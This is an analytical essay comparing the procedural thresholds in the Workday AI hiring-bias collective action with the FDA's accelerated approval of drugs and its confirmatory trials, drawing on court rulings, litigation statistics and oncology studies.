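The plaintiffs rely on disparate impact, a theory under which a practice can be illegal because it disadvantages a protected group, even if nobody intended that. They must show a significant disparity, identify the practice responsible and show that it caused the disparity. Five people's rejections cannot prove this, because younger applicants may have been rejected just as often. But Judge Rita Lin had already ruled that the complaint was plausible, and she now had to decide only whether other applicants were in a similar position.

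The order discusses two tools. Candidate Skills Match compares the skills in an application with those in the job posting and rates the match with labels such as "strong", "fair" or "low". The plaintiffs allege that the other tool, Workday Assessment Connector, learns which kinds of candidate an employer disfavours and recommends fewer of them. Workday's lawyers said at the hearing that the connector only links employers to other companies' AI, but they offered no evidence of this.

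### Why the judge found a unified policy

On 16 May 2025 Lin granted preliminary certification. The collective covers people aged 40 and over who have applied through Workday since 24 September 2020 and were not recommended. She counted an applicant as not recommended only if Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application, the result was something other than a recommendation to hire, and that result either reached the employer or led to an automatic rejection.

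Lin considered the use of Workday's AI recommendation system to be the unified policy. Whether that system disadvantages older applicants has the same answer for the whole group, so the members could try to prove it together.

Workday argued that it does not recommend anyone. Lin pointed out that the company advertised AI-driven "job recommendations" on its website, and that an applicant with a "low" match could count as not having received one. Workday also argued that each employer decides whether to switch on the AI features. Lin's definition of the collective already excluded people who applied to employers that had not done so. It also excluded applicants whom Workday had sorted only by the employer's own criteria, a situation in which, she wrote, the software would be no different from a spreadsheet.

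Workday's better argument was that the effects would vary between employers. Lin answered that in almost every large case of this kind, some divisions of a company show little or no disparity, and that statistics can still establish the overall effect. She cited a case about promotions at Costco, where the court accepted a nationwide analysis because the company's promotion practices came from top management, even though some regions showed no evidence of sex discrimination. The comparison works only if Workday's tools operate as one system, as Costco's practices did. Lin assumed this from the plaintiffs' allegations and said Workday could present evidence against it later.

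Differences in applicants' qualifications did not matter at this stage either, because the alleged injury was having to compete on unequal terms. Even an applicant who would not have got the job can suffer that injury. Qualifications could still affect who receives money.

Finally, Workday objected to the size of the group. Its customers had rejected 1.1 billion applications during the period, and Workday said a notice could invite hundreds of millions of people to sue. Lin replied that a company cannot avoid a notice merely because the alleged discrimination is widespread. Thousands of people eventually joined.

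### Should the first threshold rise as evidence comes in?

The two sides had already exchanged some evidence, so Workday proposed a sliding scale on which plaintiffs must show more as discovery progresses. Lin rejected this because she was concerned that judges would apply it inconsistently and that parties could game it. A judge would have to estimate what share of the evidence had come in, though the parties might disagree about what was missing, and then decide how much proof to require at 20% or at 90%. Either side could hold back important documents until after the judge ruled, and a defendant could raise the standard by negotiating a schedule with more discovery before the ruling. She noted that Workday had proposed such a schedule.

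This is a convincing objection to any first threshold that depends on how far an investigation has progressed. An AI developer that controlled the pace of disclosure could delay a provisional measure by handing over a lot of unimportant material. In Wald's sequential test, the threshold also stays the same as evidence accumulates.

But Wald's test uses all the evidence so far, including evidence that the system is sound, while courts that use the lenient first step often set the employer's evidence aside. A judge could consider both sides' evidence without raising the standard. Lin's reasons do not rule this out as clearly, though she also worried about weighing conflicting evidence on an incomplete record.

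Willett describes a case in which setting evidence aside was harder to defend. Truck drivers claimed that the transport company KLLM had misclassified them as independent contractors. Before the first step, the parties had completed 11 depositions, exchanged more than 19,000 documents and obtained expert evidence. The trial judge required "more than minimal evidence" of similarity, a compromise that Willett calls the "Goldilocks version", but still felt obliged to ignore some of the evidence that the drivers' situations differed. Workday offered only excerpts from the plaintiffs' depositions, four written answers and one declaration, so a fuller hearing might not have changed the result.

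### From the notice to the motion to decertify

Lin refused to narrow the collective in July 2025, as Elletson (2025) reported in *Workday Can't Shrink Collective Action Alleging AI Hiring Bias*. People had until 7 March 2026 to join, according to a notice carried by the radio station KCCR. In January 2026 the plaintiffs' lawyers disputed the judge's accusation of unreasonable delays and said that the AARP Foundation and others might join them as co-counsel, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lawyers in Workday AI Bias Suit Defend Delays, Seek Co-Counsel* (2026).

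In March 2026 Lin ruled that the ADEA allows job applicants, as well as employees, to bring disparate-impact claims, HR Dive reported. The invitation to join the collective had therefore gone ahead before she decided whether the law covered the people invited. *Workday, AI Hiring Plaintiffs Dispute Need For Immediate Appeal* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that the two sides then argued over whether a higher court should review that question immediately. If a higher court disagreed with her, the collective's claims would fail no matter how similar its members were.

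By September the plaintiffs were also seeking class action status, according to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). The proposed classes cover race, sex, age and disability. On 10 November 2026 Workday opposed class certification and, in a separate filing, asked Lin to decertify the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises both filings.

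Workday mainly argues for decertification on the ground that there is "no evidence" its AI ever scored, sorted, ranked or screened the great majority of these people. Workday also disputes that there was a unified policy. The plaintiffs now challenge three features: Candidate Skills Match, a second matching tool called Spotlight, and Fetch, which finds past applicants for recruiters. Workday says that two different companies built them and trained them on different data, and that each customer decides whether and how to use them. Lin had postponed this argument to the second step, and Workday now makes it in more detail.

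The plaintiffs' statements also describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a challenged feature and nearly 500 that had not. This helps Workday because many of the applications may fall outside the collective, since most of these employers had not enabled a feature. And if older applicants fare equally badly with and without the AI, their rejections are not evidence against it. But the comparison is crude, because most applications fail anyway. If a tool cut an older applicant's chance of an interview from 6% to 3%, there would still be a long list of rejections from both groups of employers. Detecting such an effect would require comparing interview rates for older and younger applicants.

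So far nobody appears to have done this. Workday says that the data from discovery do not include ages, and that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age and declined to give an opinion on causation. The notice enlarged the group, and the people who joined know their own ages. But they are volunteers and all at least 40, so their records cannot provide the most important evidence, which is how older applicants fared compared with younger ones.

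The plaintiffs can still draw on Lin's reasoning from 2025. She thought the AI's effect was a common question even if it varied between employers, and that a failure to prove it would also be common to the group. She also expected Workday to be able to obtain much of the data. The company can see which customers have enabled AI features and can look up an applicant's skills score if the customer agrees, and its contracts make an exception for court orders. Graduation dates could stand in for age. The gaps may therefore reflect what the parties requested and handed over, and do not show that the AI did not affect these applicants. But the plaintiffs have had since May 2025 to fill them, and a judge can reasonably expect evidence at the second step, even though allegations were enough at the first.

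Lin is due to hear both motions on 9 March 2027, nearly 22 months after preliminary certification. The notice has protected people's right to sue, but it has not restricted Workday's software or protected applicants from discrimination, if there is any. Waiting for the second step therefore does Workday little harm. Late confirmatory trials cause a similar problem of delay in drug regulation. If Lin decertifies the collective, more than 15,000 people will have to decide whether to sue on their own, and few will have a claim large enough to cover the cost.

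### Four standards for the same notice

Since 2021, three federal appeals courts have replaced the lenient first step, each with a different standard. If Mobley had sued in Texas, Ohio or Illinois, he would have needed stronger evidence before anyone received a notice.

| Standard | Where it applies | What plaintiffs must show before notice goes out |
|---|---|---|
| Two-step test | Most federal courts, including the Ninth Circuit | Substantial allegations or a modest factual showing of similarity |
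| Richards v. Eli Lilly (2025) | Seventh Circuit | A material factual dispute about similarity |
| Clark v. A&L Homecare (2023) | Sixth Circuit | A "strong likelihood" of similarity |
| Swales v. KLLM (2021) | Fifth Circuit | That the recipients are actually similar |

Swales, the truck drivers' case, came first. Willett argued that the law permits notice only to people who are actually similarly situated, so a judge must "rigorously scrutinize" the group from the outset. The judge can order limited discovery for this purpose and must consider all the available evidence. In KLLM's case, that included 41 pay arrangements and over 400 drivers who had hired their own employees. Although the opinion does not use the phrase "preponderance of the evidence," other courts and lawyers read it as requiring that standard, under which similarity must be more likely than not.

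Writing for the Sixth Circuit, Kethledge (2023) rejected both the lenient test and Swales in *Brooke Clark v. A&L Homecare & Training Ctr*, a case about home health aides. He reasoned that a judge cannot make a final decision about absent people because they often know facts that the parties before the court do not. For example, an employer's records might show that an aide worked less than 40 hours a week, while the aide could testify to working more. But he also thought that courts should avoid inviting people to sue who turn out to be ineligible. His solution was to require a "strong likelihood", which is more than a genuine factual dispute but less than a preponderance. A probability below 50% can therefore meet the standard, although most people would take the phrase to mean a higher one.

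Kethledge borrowed this standard from the preliminary injunction, an order that restrains someone before trial. A judge deciding whether to grant one also considers irreparable injury, harm to other people and the public interest. Kethledge thought those three questions did not apply to a notice. The cost rule suggests that they matter, since the right threshold depends on how much a mistake would harm each side. Workers may lose their claims if a notice goes out too late. A notice that reaches ineligible people may do little more than confuse them or, as employers fear, put pressure on the defendant.

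In Richards, an employee accuses the drug company Eli Lilly of passing over workers older than 40 for promotion. *7th Circ. FLSA Notice Test Adds Flexibility, Raises Questions* (Ojserkis, 2025), written by a lawyer who represents workers, explains the Seventh Circuit's ruling. The plaintiffs must produce evidence of a material factual dispute over whether a common policy affected the group, and the employer may submit evidence in reply. If a dispute remains, the judge can keep the two steps, sending the notice first and deciding on similarity later, or order limited discovery and decide before anyone receives a notice. Judges can therefore fit the procedure to the case, but neither side can easily predict which route a judge will take.

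Of the stricter standards, the one in Richards best meets the objection to ignoring evidence without demanding too much too soon. It would also avoid most of Lin's concern about a sliding scale, because the judge only has to find that the evidence conflicts, not decide which side is right. A plaintiff would still struggle if the company held the evidence needed to create a dispute. In the Workday case, the five applicants' statements and the company's website might have been enough to create one, though Workday could have answered with evidence that its features work separately.

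Eli Lilly asked the Supreme Court to set a standard, or even to overrule Hoffmann-La Roche and end court-assisted notice (SCOTUSblog, *Eli Lilly & Co. v. Richards*). The Court refused to hear the case on 12 January 2026, which left four approaches in use (Law360, *Justices Leave in Place 4 Collective Certification Approaches*, 2026). On 23 February it also turned down the restaurant chain Cracker Barrel, which had challenged the Ninth Circuit's decision to keep the two-step test (SCOTUSblog, *Cracker Barrel Old Country Store, Inc. v. Harrington*). These refusals do not endorse the rulings below, but they mean that the lenient test still applies in California, where the Workday case is.

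### Does a notice force employers to settle?

Employers' main complaint about the lenient test is that the notice pressures them to settle as well as informing workers. Kethledge wrote that notice can easily increase the number of plaintiffs a hundredfold, and that this often forces the defendant to settle. Suppose ten workers each claim $5,000, so the employer could lose $50,000. If a notice brings in 990 more workers with similar claims, it could lose $5 million. An employer with only a 10% chance of losing might rationally pay $500,000 to settle these unproven claims, or more if a trial would be expensive. The Seventh Circuit shared this worry and wrote of "strongarming settlements" in a passage of Richards quoted by the law firm Littler. Twenty-one states made a similar complaint to the Supreme Court about the cost of premature certification, according to Law360's *Eli Lilly and Company,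 et al., Petitioners v. Monica Richards*.

Judge Helene White, who dissented in part in Clark, was not persuaded that there was a crisis. Lawsuits of all kinds commonly settle, she wrote, and a judge can reverse the decision on similarity as new facts emerge. Employers also have the pay and hours records, so they can make an informed decision about settling. Congress had amended the wage law in 1996, 2007 and 2010 without changing collective actions.

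The point about records is stronger for wages than for AI. An employer can check its payroll to see whether it underpaid someone, but Workday cannot tell from a single score whether its software disadvantages older people. Finding out would require a statistical analysis of data that its customers partly control. A company in this position may settle because it is uncertain, whether or not its product is discriminatory.

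More claims also mean a larger settlement when the claims are valid. That is part of the purpose of a collective action, because few workers would hire a lawyer to recover $5,000. Judging whether notices cause unjust settlements would require knowing how many employers paid despite having done nothing wrong, and cases usually settle before a court decides whether the employer did anything wrong.

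A stricter standard for sending notice can delay it until some workers' claims have expired. Wage claims normally expire after two years, or three if the violation was wilful. In the Clark case, notice was to go out 361 days after the complaint, even under the lenient test. An aide who had left A&L 13 months before the suit began could have joined on the day of filing, but the two-year limit would have passed before the notice arrived. Judge John Bush joined Kethledge's opinion in full but warned that the new standard would lengthen the wait, and he urged courts to pause the time limit for potential members. Ojserkis reports that judges in the Sixth Circuit now do this regularly.

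Pausing the filing deadline removes much of the harm from a higher first threshold, but the judge decides whether to allow it, and it does not give plaintiffs access to the evidence. Employers usually know how to reach the other workers, while the plaintiffs' lawyers do not. Ojserkis, quoted in Law360, says those workers may have information that shows whether they are similarly situated. If they hear about the case only after the court has decided that question, their evidence comes too late. A demanding first threshold can therefore keep out the evidence needed to meet it, a problem Kaplow identified for lawsuits in general.

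### What the counts of rulings can and cannot tell

Duane Morris, a law firm that defends employers, publishes annual counts of certification rulings in wage cases. The table combines figures from *Trend #2*, by Maatman and Riley, two of the firm's lawyers, with early 2026 figures from their *DMCAR Mid-Year Review* (2026).

| Period | First-step rulings | Notice allowed | Second-step rulings | Employer won decertification |
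|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 219 | 180 (82%) | 18 | 9 |
| 2023 | 165 | 125 (76%) | 18 | 8 |
| 2024 | 156 | 124 (79%) | 15 | 5 |
| 2025 | 135 | 103 (76%) | 13 | 5 |
| January–June 2026 | 67 | 39 (58%) | 2 | 1 |

The counts contain small inconsistencies. The text also gives the 2023 total as 167, and the firm's *Wage & Hour Class And Collective Action Review* (2025) reports 125 successes in 157 motions for 2024, or 80%. A firm that defends employers has an interest in showing that plaintiffs win easily, and the same review says that the two-step process gives plaintiffs "substantial settlement leverage" for little work. But the individual totals are not obviously slanted, and White used similar figures from another law firm to argue the opposite, that the lenient standard has some force. By that firm's count, plaintiffs won 81% of these motions in 2021, so judges denied about one in five.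 White added that judges often approve a notice for only part of the proposed group, which a simple success rate does not show.

From 2022 to 2025, judges allowed notice 532 times and made 64 rulings on decertification, about one for every eight notices. The ratio is approximate because some of those rulings concerned notices from earlier years, and some recent cases will reach the second step later. Even so, most collectives evidently never receive the stricter second review. Many settle first, and in others the employer may not ask for decertification or the case may end for a different reason.

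Employers won 27 of the 64 second-step rulings, or 42%. The share of notices that went to people who were not similarly situated could be well above or below that, because the cases that reach a second ruling are not a random sample. Employers choose when to seek decertification and will tend to do so when the members' circumstances look different. An employer with little hope of splitting the group has more reason to settle, which removes strong collectives from the count. Plaintiffs with a weak collective may settle cheaply, which removes weak ones. Nobody knows how these effects balance. A collective that a judge splits up also isn't necessarily a false alarm, because the members may have valid claims that differ.

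The success rate at the first step has fallen quickly. Maatman and Riley counted 58 successes in 71 rulings (82%) for the first half of 2025. Subtracting these from the full-year total leaves 45 in 64 (70%) for the second half, and the rate then fell to 39 in 67 (58%) in the first half of 2026. If the rulings were independent and the true rate had not changed, a gap as large as that between 82% and 58% would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. The timing fits Richards, which the Seventh Circuit decided in August 2025, but one circuit is unlikely to account for the whole fall. The Fifth and Sixth Circuits cannot explain it either, because they produced only three of the 67 rulings. Plaintiffs may have brought weaker cases, or judges elsewhere may have become more demanding without formally changing the test.

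A success rate can also stay the same while the standard rises. Judges in the Sixth Circuit made 36 first-step rulings in 2022, the last full year before Clark, but only ten in 2024 and three in 2025. Plaintiffs won eight of the ten in 2024, almost exactly the national rate for that year. Maatman and Riley think the extra time and expense led lawyers to file elsewhere. They attribute part of the national decline to agreements that send workers' claims to private arbitration, but first-step rulings fell by 38% nationally from 2022 to 2025, compared with 92% in the Sixth Circuit.

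Some of the missing cases were presumably weak ones that a stricter standard ought to deter. Others may have been sound claims that were too expensive to prove early, and those workers do not appear in any count of rulings. Lawyers may also find it harder to move cases to other courts. The Ninth Circuit kept the two-step test but required each person who joins to show a sufficient connection between their claim and the state where the court sits. Ojserkis told Law360 that any collective covering several states will therefore have to sue where the employer is based. Workday is based in California, so its case can stay under the lenient test, but workers at a national company based in Ohio would have to meet the stricter one.

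## The FDA's accelerated approval of drugs

Most collective actions end before a court carries out the stricter review. Accelerated approval links its two steps more closely, because the FDA can require a company to run the trial that decides whether its drug stays approved. The agency created the pathway in 1992 in response to the AIDS crisis, when the usual trials were delaying access to treatments for a fatal disease. By June 2025 it had granted 333 accelerated approvals, according to the FDA's *CDER Drug and Biologic Accelerated Approvals Based on a Surrogate Endpoint* (2025).

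### From tumour shrinkage to approval

Trials can take years to measure what matters to patients, which is how they feel, how well they function and how long they live. A surrogate endpoint, such as tumour shrinkage, is a quicker measurement used instead. Tests of an AI model's dangerous abilities are surrogates in a similar sense. Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond (2026), in *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway*, explain that a good surrogate must do more than correlate with the outcome. A drug that changes the surrogate must also change the outcome. Patients whose tumours shrink, for example, may live longer partly because they were healthier to begin with.

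There is strong evidence that a few surrogates predict clinical benefit. The FDA grants ordinary approval to drugs that lower LDL cholesterol, for example, because lowering it is known to reduce the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Accelerated approval is for less certain cases. The statute, the U.S. Code's *Expedited approval of drugs for serious or life-threatening diseases or conditions*, requires either an effect on a surrogate that is "reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit" or early clinical results that are reasonably likely to predict an effect on death or irreversible illness.

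The FDA approves a drug for a particular use, called an indication. Doctors can then prescribe the drug while the company runs a confirmatory trial. If the trial verifies the benefit, the FDA converts the indication to regular approval. If not, the agency can withdraw that indication and leave the drug's other uses in place.

The first threshold is low only for the evidence linking the surrogate to a benefit, which need not come from well-controlled trials. The statute still requires the usual "substantial evidence" of the drug's effect on the surrogate. A company must prove, for example, that its cancer drug shrinks tumours, but only has to show that shrinking them is likely to help patients.

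Accelerated approval often rests on little data. Tibau, Cliff and colleagues (2025), in *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval*, examined 133 cancer indications that the FDA later converted to regular approval or withdrew. The main trials behind the accelerated approvals had a median of 130 patients, and about two-thirds had no comparison group.

### A low bar that lets products in

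Accelerated approval allows a drug to be used, whereas most provisional measures against AI harm would restrict a product. A false positive therefore means that patients use an ineffective drug under accelerated approval, but that a harmless product is restricted under such an AI measure.

| | Low bar for admitting a drug | Low bar for restricting an AI product |
|---|---|---|
| If the early decision is wrong | Patients take a drug that does not help them | People lose the use of a harmless product |
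| If the regulator waits for proof | Patients go without a drug that works | The product goes on injuring people |
| If the later review is late | The company keeps selling an unproven drug | The company stays under a restriction it may not deserve |

The rule for setting a threshold applies to approvals as well as restrictions. Let *p* now be the probability that a drug works, *B* the benefit of having it during the wait for better evidence if it works, and *H* the harm of using it during that time if it does not. Early approval is worthwhile when *p* exceeds *H* / (*H* + *B*). If *B* is 30 and *H* is 10, the threshold is 25%. If an existing treatment already provides two-thirds of the benefit, *B* falls to 10 and the threshold rises to 50%. Under the statute, the FDA must likewise consider how severe the disease is and whether patients have alternatives.

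The two arrangements also give companies opposite incentives. A company with an accelerated approval has little reason to hurry the confirmatory trial, because it earns money while the trial runs and could lose the approval if the trial fails. A company under a restriction wants the review as soon as possible. The slow confirmatory trials in drug regulation are therefore a poor guide to how developers would behave under a restriction, though they might predict how developers would behave with a provisional licence.

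The FDA sometimes restricts drugs at short notice too. Elevidys is a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a disease that destroys the muscles of young boys. After several patients died of acute liver failure, the agency bypassed its normal withdrawal procedure and demanded that the manufacturer, Sarepta, stop shipping the drug. Restricting a treatment can burden the same people the restriction is meant to protect. Patients and parents campaigned to have Elevidys back, Kaltenboeck and colleagues report, and the FDA soon allowed treatment again for boys who could still walk.

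### What became of 46 cancer approvals

In *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*, Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024) followed 46 cancer indications, each for more than five years, that had received accelerated approval from the FDA between 2013 and 2017. The researchers checked what the FDA later decided and whether confirmatory trials had shown that patients lived longer or had a better quality of life.

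| FDA's decision | Indications | Result of confirmatory trials | Indications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Converted to regular approval | 29 (63%) | Longer survival or better quality of life | 20 (43%) |
| Withdrawn | 10 (22%) | Neither | 19 (41%) |
| Unresolved | 7 (15%) | No results yet | 7 (15%) |

If all seven missing results were positive, the share with a proven benefit would rise from 43% to 59%. Both figures are far above the 19% of early measures that addressed a real harm in the worked example, so this first threshold is not especially low. The study may also have missed some benefits, because it counted only confirmatory trials. Healio's *'Substantial uncertainty' about clinical value of most accelerated approval cancer drugs* (2024) notes that other large studies with longer follow-up may have found more.

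The FDA converted 29 indications to regular approval, but only 20 had a proven benefit, so at least nine passed the second stage without one. Conversion doesn't require proof that a drug helps patients live longer or better. Liu and colleagues examined the evidence behind all 48 conversions among cancer drugs that had received accelerated approval between 2013 and 2023. The FDA relied on survival in 19 cases, progression-free survival (the time before the cancer grows or the patient dies) in 21, and tumour response in seven. It converted the remaining indication despite a negative trial.

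The second stage therefore often used another surrogate. It could still add information, since a larger trial with a comparison group is better evidence than a small trial without one. But if progression-free survival is a poor guide to how long patients live, a second trial that measures it will not reveal the problem, because both stages share the same source of error.

### The defence of surrogate endpoints

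A trial can fail to show longer survival even when a drug prolongs life, because patients in the comparison group often receive the drug once their cancer progresses. Suppose the drug adds six months of life no matter when patients start it, and 60% of the comparison group switch to it. That group gains 3.6 months on average, so the trial shows a difference of only 2.4 months. Researchers could avoid this by forbidding the switch, but that would deny dying patients a drug that may work.

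Kaltenboeck and colleagues also note that some trials are too small to detect a difference in survival, and that companies may struggle to recruit very ill patients. Companies therefore test the drug at an earlier stage of the disease, where a large gain in survival may be harder to demonstrate. In the 2013–2023 group, 30 of the 48 conversions were for a different indication from the original, often an earlier line of treatment.

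Many confirmatory trials also report no results on quality of life, so they don't show whether patients felt better. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* (Tibau, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) examined 102 cancer indications that the FDA had converted from accelerated to full approval. Only 35 of the confirmatory trials had reported results on quality of life, and 14 of those showed a significant improvement.

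These are good reasons not to treat every drug without proven benefit as useless, but weaker reasons to rely on surrogates at the second stage. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) reports that tumour response and progression-free survival are only weakly to moderately associated with survival or quality of life. Surrogates also measure a drug's intended effect and can miss its harms. Avastin delayed the growth of breast cancer in its first trial but did not prolong life, which Kaltenboeck and colleagues attribute to deaths caused by the treatment.

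A large effect on a surrogate is more convincing than a small one. When Tibau, Cliff and colleagues rated the trials behind early approvals on a European scale of clinical benefit, the odds of later withdrawal were 4.6 times as high for drugs rated low as for the others. But the FDA has accepted very small effects. Exondys 51, another Sarepta drug for Duchenne, is meant to restore dystrophin, a protein that patients lack. Key FDA staff thought that at least 10% of the normal level would be reasonably likely to predict a benefit. The drug produced less than 1%, yet the FDA approved it in 2016. Sarepta missed the deadline for confirmatory data and still sells the drug.

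The FDA sometimes grants regular approval even when a proper confirmatory trial has disappointing results. In the trial of Elevidys, treated boys improved by 2.6 points on a 34-point scale of movement and boys on placebo by 1.9, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Some secondary measures looked better, including how quickly the boys could stand up, and families said these gains mattered to them. The FDA granted regular approval for boys who could walk. The trial was not designed to test those secondary measures, and when there are several, one may look good by chance, though the families may be right that such gains matter.

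Converting an accelerated approval to a regular one also removes the FDA's main way of getting better evidence. The agency can't ask for further trials once a drug has regular approval, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, and the company has little incentive to run a trial that might fail.

### What early access was worth

Some successful drugs help much more than others, so the share that succeed is not enough to judge whether the low first threshold was worthwhile. Naci and colleagues estimated what early access had achieved, compared with waiting for the confirmatory trial, for people on Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older adults. They considered 90 cancer indications approved between 2012 and 2020.

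About 179,000 patients received a drug during its provisional period. Of these, 45% took one that was later shown to prolong life, and 17% took one for a use that the FDA eventually withdrew. All the patients together gained an estimated 76,000 years of life, an average of about five months each. Three approvals, two for lung cancer and one for melanoma, accounted for 68% of the years gained.

Patients would therefore have lost few years of life under a somewhat stricter threshold that still admitted those three drugs, but a great many under one that delayed them. Regulators can't know in advance which drugs will be exceptional, although a large early effect is a useful clue.

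Early access added $20.1 billion to Medicare's spending, or about $263,000 per year of life gained. The cost per year of life gained was about $26,000 for melanoma and $4.5 million for breast cancer. These are model estimates. Naci and colleagues had to infer from insurance claims which indication each patient was treated for. When a prescription could have been for several uses, they assigned it to one that prolonged life. They measured length of life but not its quality.

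### Delay as a warning sign

The longer a company takes to confirm that a drug works, the more patients take it without knowing whether it helps. Tibau, Hwang and colleagues found that conversion to regular approval took a median of 3.1 years for the 102 indications that were converted, but the time varied widely.

| Feature of the drug or trial | Median years to regular approval, with the feature | Without it |
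|---|---|---|
| Confirmatory trial already running at early approval | 2.78 | 5.59 |
| Confirmatory trial showed longer survival | 2.15 | 3.70 |
| Confirmatory trial showed better quality of life | 2.29 | 4.22 |
| Label carried the FDA's most serious safety warning | 4.61 | 2.90 |

The most effective drugs were confirmed soonest, partly because a trial needs fewer patients to detect a large effect and may meet its criteria for stopping early. Companies may also put more effort into trials they expect to succeed.

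A long wait for regular approval is some evidence that a drug does not extend survival. Of the indications that were eventually converted to regular approval, a third had shown a survival benefit, and three-quarters of those were converted within 3.4 years. Half of the others were still waiting after 3.7 years. Among all the indications still waiting at that point, at most about 20% would go on to show a survival benefit, down from 33% at the start. Doctors and patients can reasonably lose some confidence in a drug whose trial is overdue, even if nobody has reported a bad result.

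Starting the trial before approval also seems to speed the withdrawal of indications that fail. Among the 31 withdrawn indications in the other study by Tibau and colleagues, the median time to withdrawal was 3.8 years when the trial had begun before approval and 7.3 years when it had not. These are associations, so they may exaggerate the effect of starting early. A company with a weak drug may delay its trial, and forcing it to start sooner would not improve the drug, though it would produce the negative results sooner.

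A second delay comes between negative results and withdrawal. Craven (2025), in *Study finds use of cancer medications declines after withdrawal of accelerated approval*, reports on research by Hwang and colleagues into four indications that failed. Negative results appeared 12 to 113 months after approval, and withdrawal followed 1 to 47 months later. In three of the four cases, use of the drug had been rising until the negative results appeared, and then fell. Doctors or insurers evidently reacted to the results, so publishing them offers some protection even when the regulator is slow. But use did not fall to zero, and four cases among commercially insured patients are a small basis for generalising.

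### Makena and Aduhelm

Makena was an injection for preventing premature birth. After its confirmatory trial failed, the FDA proposed to withdraw it, but the manufacturer contested the proposal. Kaltenboeck and colleagues report that withdrawal took 30 months, and pregnant women could still receive the drug throughout. The FDA had the evidence from the second stage but could not act on it quickly.

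The FDA used the two thresholds in the wrong order when it reviewed Aduhelm, a treatment for Alzheimer's disease. It first considered regular approval, and its advisory committee voted against because the evidence that patients benefited was too weak. In June 2021 the agency gave the drug accelerated approval instead, because it removed amyloid plaque from the brain. Three committee members resigned. Accelerated approval is meant for drugs whose clinical benefit has yet to be tested, but the company had already tested Aduhelm's, and the results were not good enough. The stricter threshold offers little protection if a drug that fails it can then qualify under the lower one.

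The manufacturer, Biogen, initially charged $56,000 a year. Medicare decided to cover drugs of this type only if more evidence was gathered, in effect adding its own second stage. Critics objected that an insurer was demanding clinical data that the FDA had not required.

These were extreme cases of a common problem. In 2022 government inspectors found that, of 104 drugs with unfinished confirmatory trials, 35 had trials that were past their original completion dates. Eglovitch (2023) reports in *Study* that more than half of the confirmatory studies for drugs approved between 2012 and mid-2021 were late, and that manufacturers faced few consequences.

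### The 2022 reform

In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA stronger powers over the second stage. The agency may now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants accelerated approval. It must set the trial's conditions, which may include enrolment targets and a completion date, by the approval date. Companies report on progress about every 180 days instead of once a year.

The reform also created a faster procedure for withdrawal. The FDA can use it if the company doesn't pursue the trial diligently, if the trial fails to verify the benefit, if other evidence leaves the drug's safety or effectiveness unproven, or if the company promotes the drug misleadingly. The agency must first explain its reasons, offer the company a meeting and a written appeal, and answer public comments. It must also consult an advisory committee if the company asks and no committee has yet advised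 on the withdrawal. The statute sets no deadline for these steps, and the drug stays approved until the FDA completes them.

Under the original regulations, the FDA could already withdraw a drug if the company did not carry out the required trials diligently, as FDA Law Blog points out. The requirement to start trials early is a bigger change, because it applies while the company still needs the agency's approval.

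Starting early also makes a trial easier to complete. Once a drug is on sale, patients have less reason to join a study in which they might be assigned to the comparison group. The FDA's draft guidance *Accelerated Approval and Considerations for Determining Whether a Confirmatory Trial is Underway* (2025) says that the trial should have a realistic completion date, that the company's progress should give confidence it will meet that date, and that enrolment should have begun. If recruitment is likely to collapse after approval, the FDA may want enrolment to be complete beforehand. A company can also use one trial for both stages, analysing the surrogate early and the clinical outcome later. RAPS reported that an earlier draft also ruled out accelerated approval where an adequate confirmatory trial is not feasible.

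The FDA sometimes approves drugs for rare diseases before a confirmatory trial is underway. Barth syndrome, which weakens the hearts of boys, affects fewer than 150 patients in the United States. Stealth BioTherapeutics, which developed the drug Forzinity to treat it, had planned to pay for the confirmatory trial by selling a voucher that it would receive only on approval. The FDA approved Forzinity in September 2025 and gave the company until early 2026 to begin enrolling patients. If the FDA had required the trial to start first, the drug might never have become available, but approving it first brings back the risk that the reform was meant to remove, that the trial will be delayed or never completed.

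The rule may change less than its supporters hope, because companies had already begun the confirmatory trial before approval in 100 of the 133 converted or withdrawn indications that Tibau, Cliff and colleagues studied. Trials can also fall behind after they start. *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* found that 18 of 67 US cancer drugs still awaiting confirmation were past their deadlines.

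### Withdrawals before and after the reform

Withdrawals have become more common, but the increase began before Congress passed the new law. The FDA's list of cancer indications that have lost accelerated approval, *Withdrawn*, had 31 entries in May 2026. Eight dated from before 2021, 14 from 2021 and 2022, nine from 2023 and 2024, and none from 2025. In 2021, the FDA's cancer centre began a programme to monitor these approvals, which may explain the rise better than the law does.

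Only one company has contested a withdrawal under the new procedure. The maker of Pepaxto, a drug for the blood cancer multiple myeloma, fought the FDA's proposal to withdraw it, and the process took seven months. Under the old procedure, it had taken 30 months for Makena and 11 months for Avastin's use in breast cancer. One case isn't enough to tell how much of the difference was due to the law. By the time the agency finished, Pepaxto had been approved for almost three years.

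Two withdrawals in 2026 show that it can take much longer to get evidence about a drug than to act on it. One was of Zepzelca, which received accelerated approval for small cell lung cancer in June 2020. In its confirmatory trial of 724 patients, those who took Zepzelca alone lived a median of 8.7 months, compared with 10.7 months for those on older chemotherapy, according to *FDA Withdraws Zepzelca Approval for Previously Treated Small Cell Lung Cancer* (Attobrah, 2026). The company announced the result on 12 June 2026, six years after the approval, and the FDA withdrew the indication 110 days later, on 30 September. Zepzelca caused serious side effects in fewer patients than chemotherapy did (35% against 64%), so some patients might still have preferred it.

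The other drug, Tazverik, proved dangerous. The FDA approved it in 2020 for a rare sarcoma and for follicular lymphoma, a slow-growing blood cancer. The evidence for sarcoma was thin, since tumours had responded in only about 15% of patients (OncLive, 2026). The planned confirmatory trial raised doubts from the start (Sutter, 2020, *Confirmatory Trial Worries Clouded Tazverik's Accelerated Approval*).

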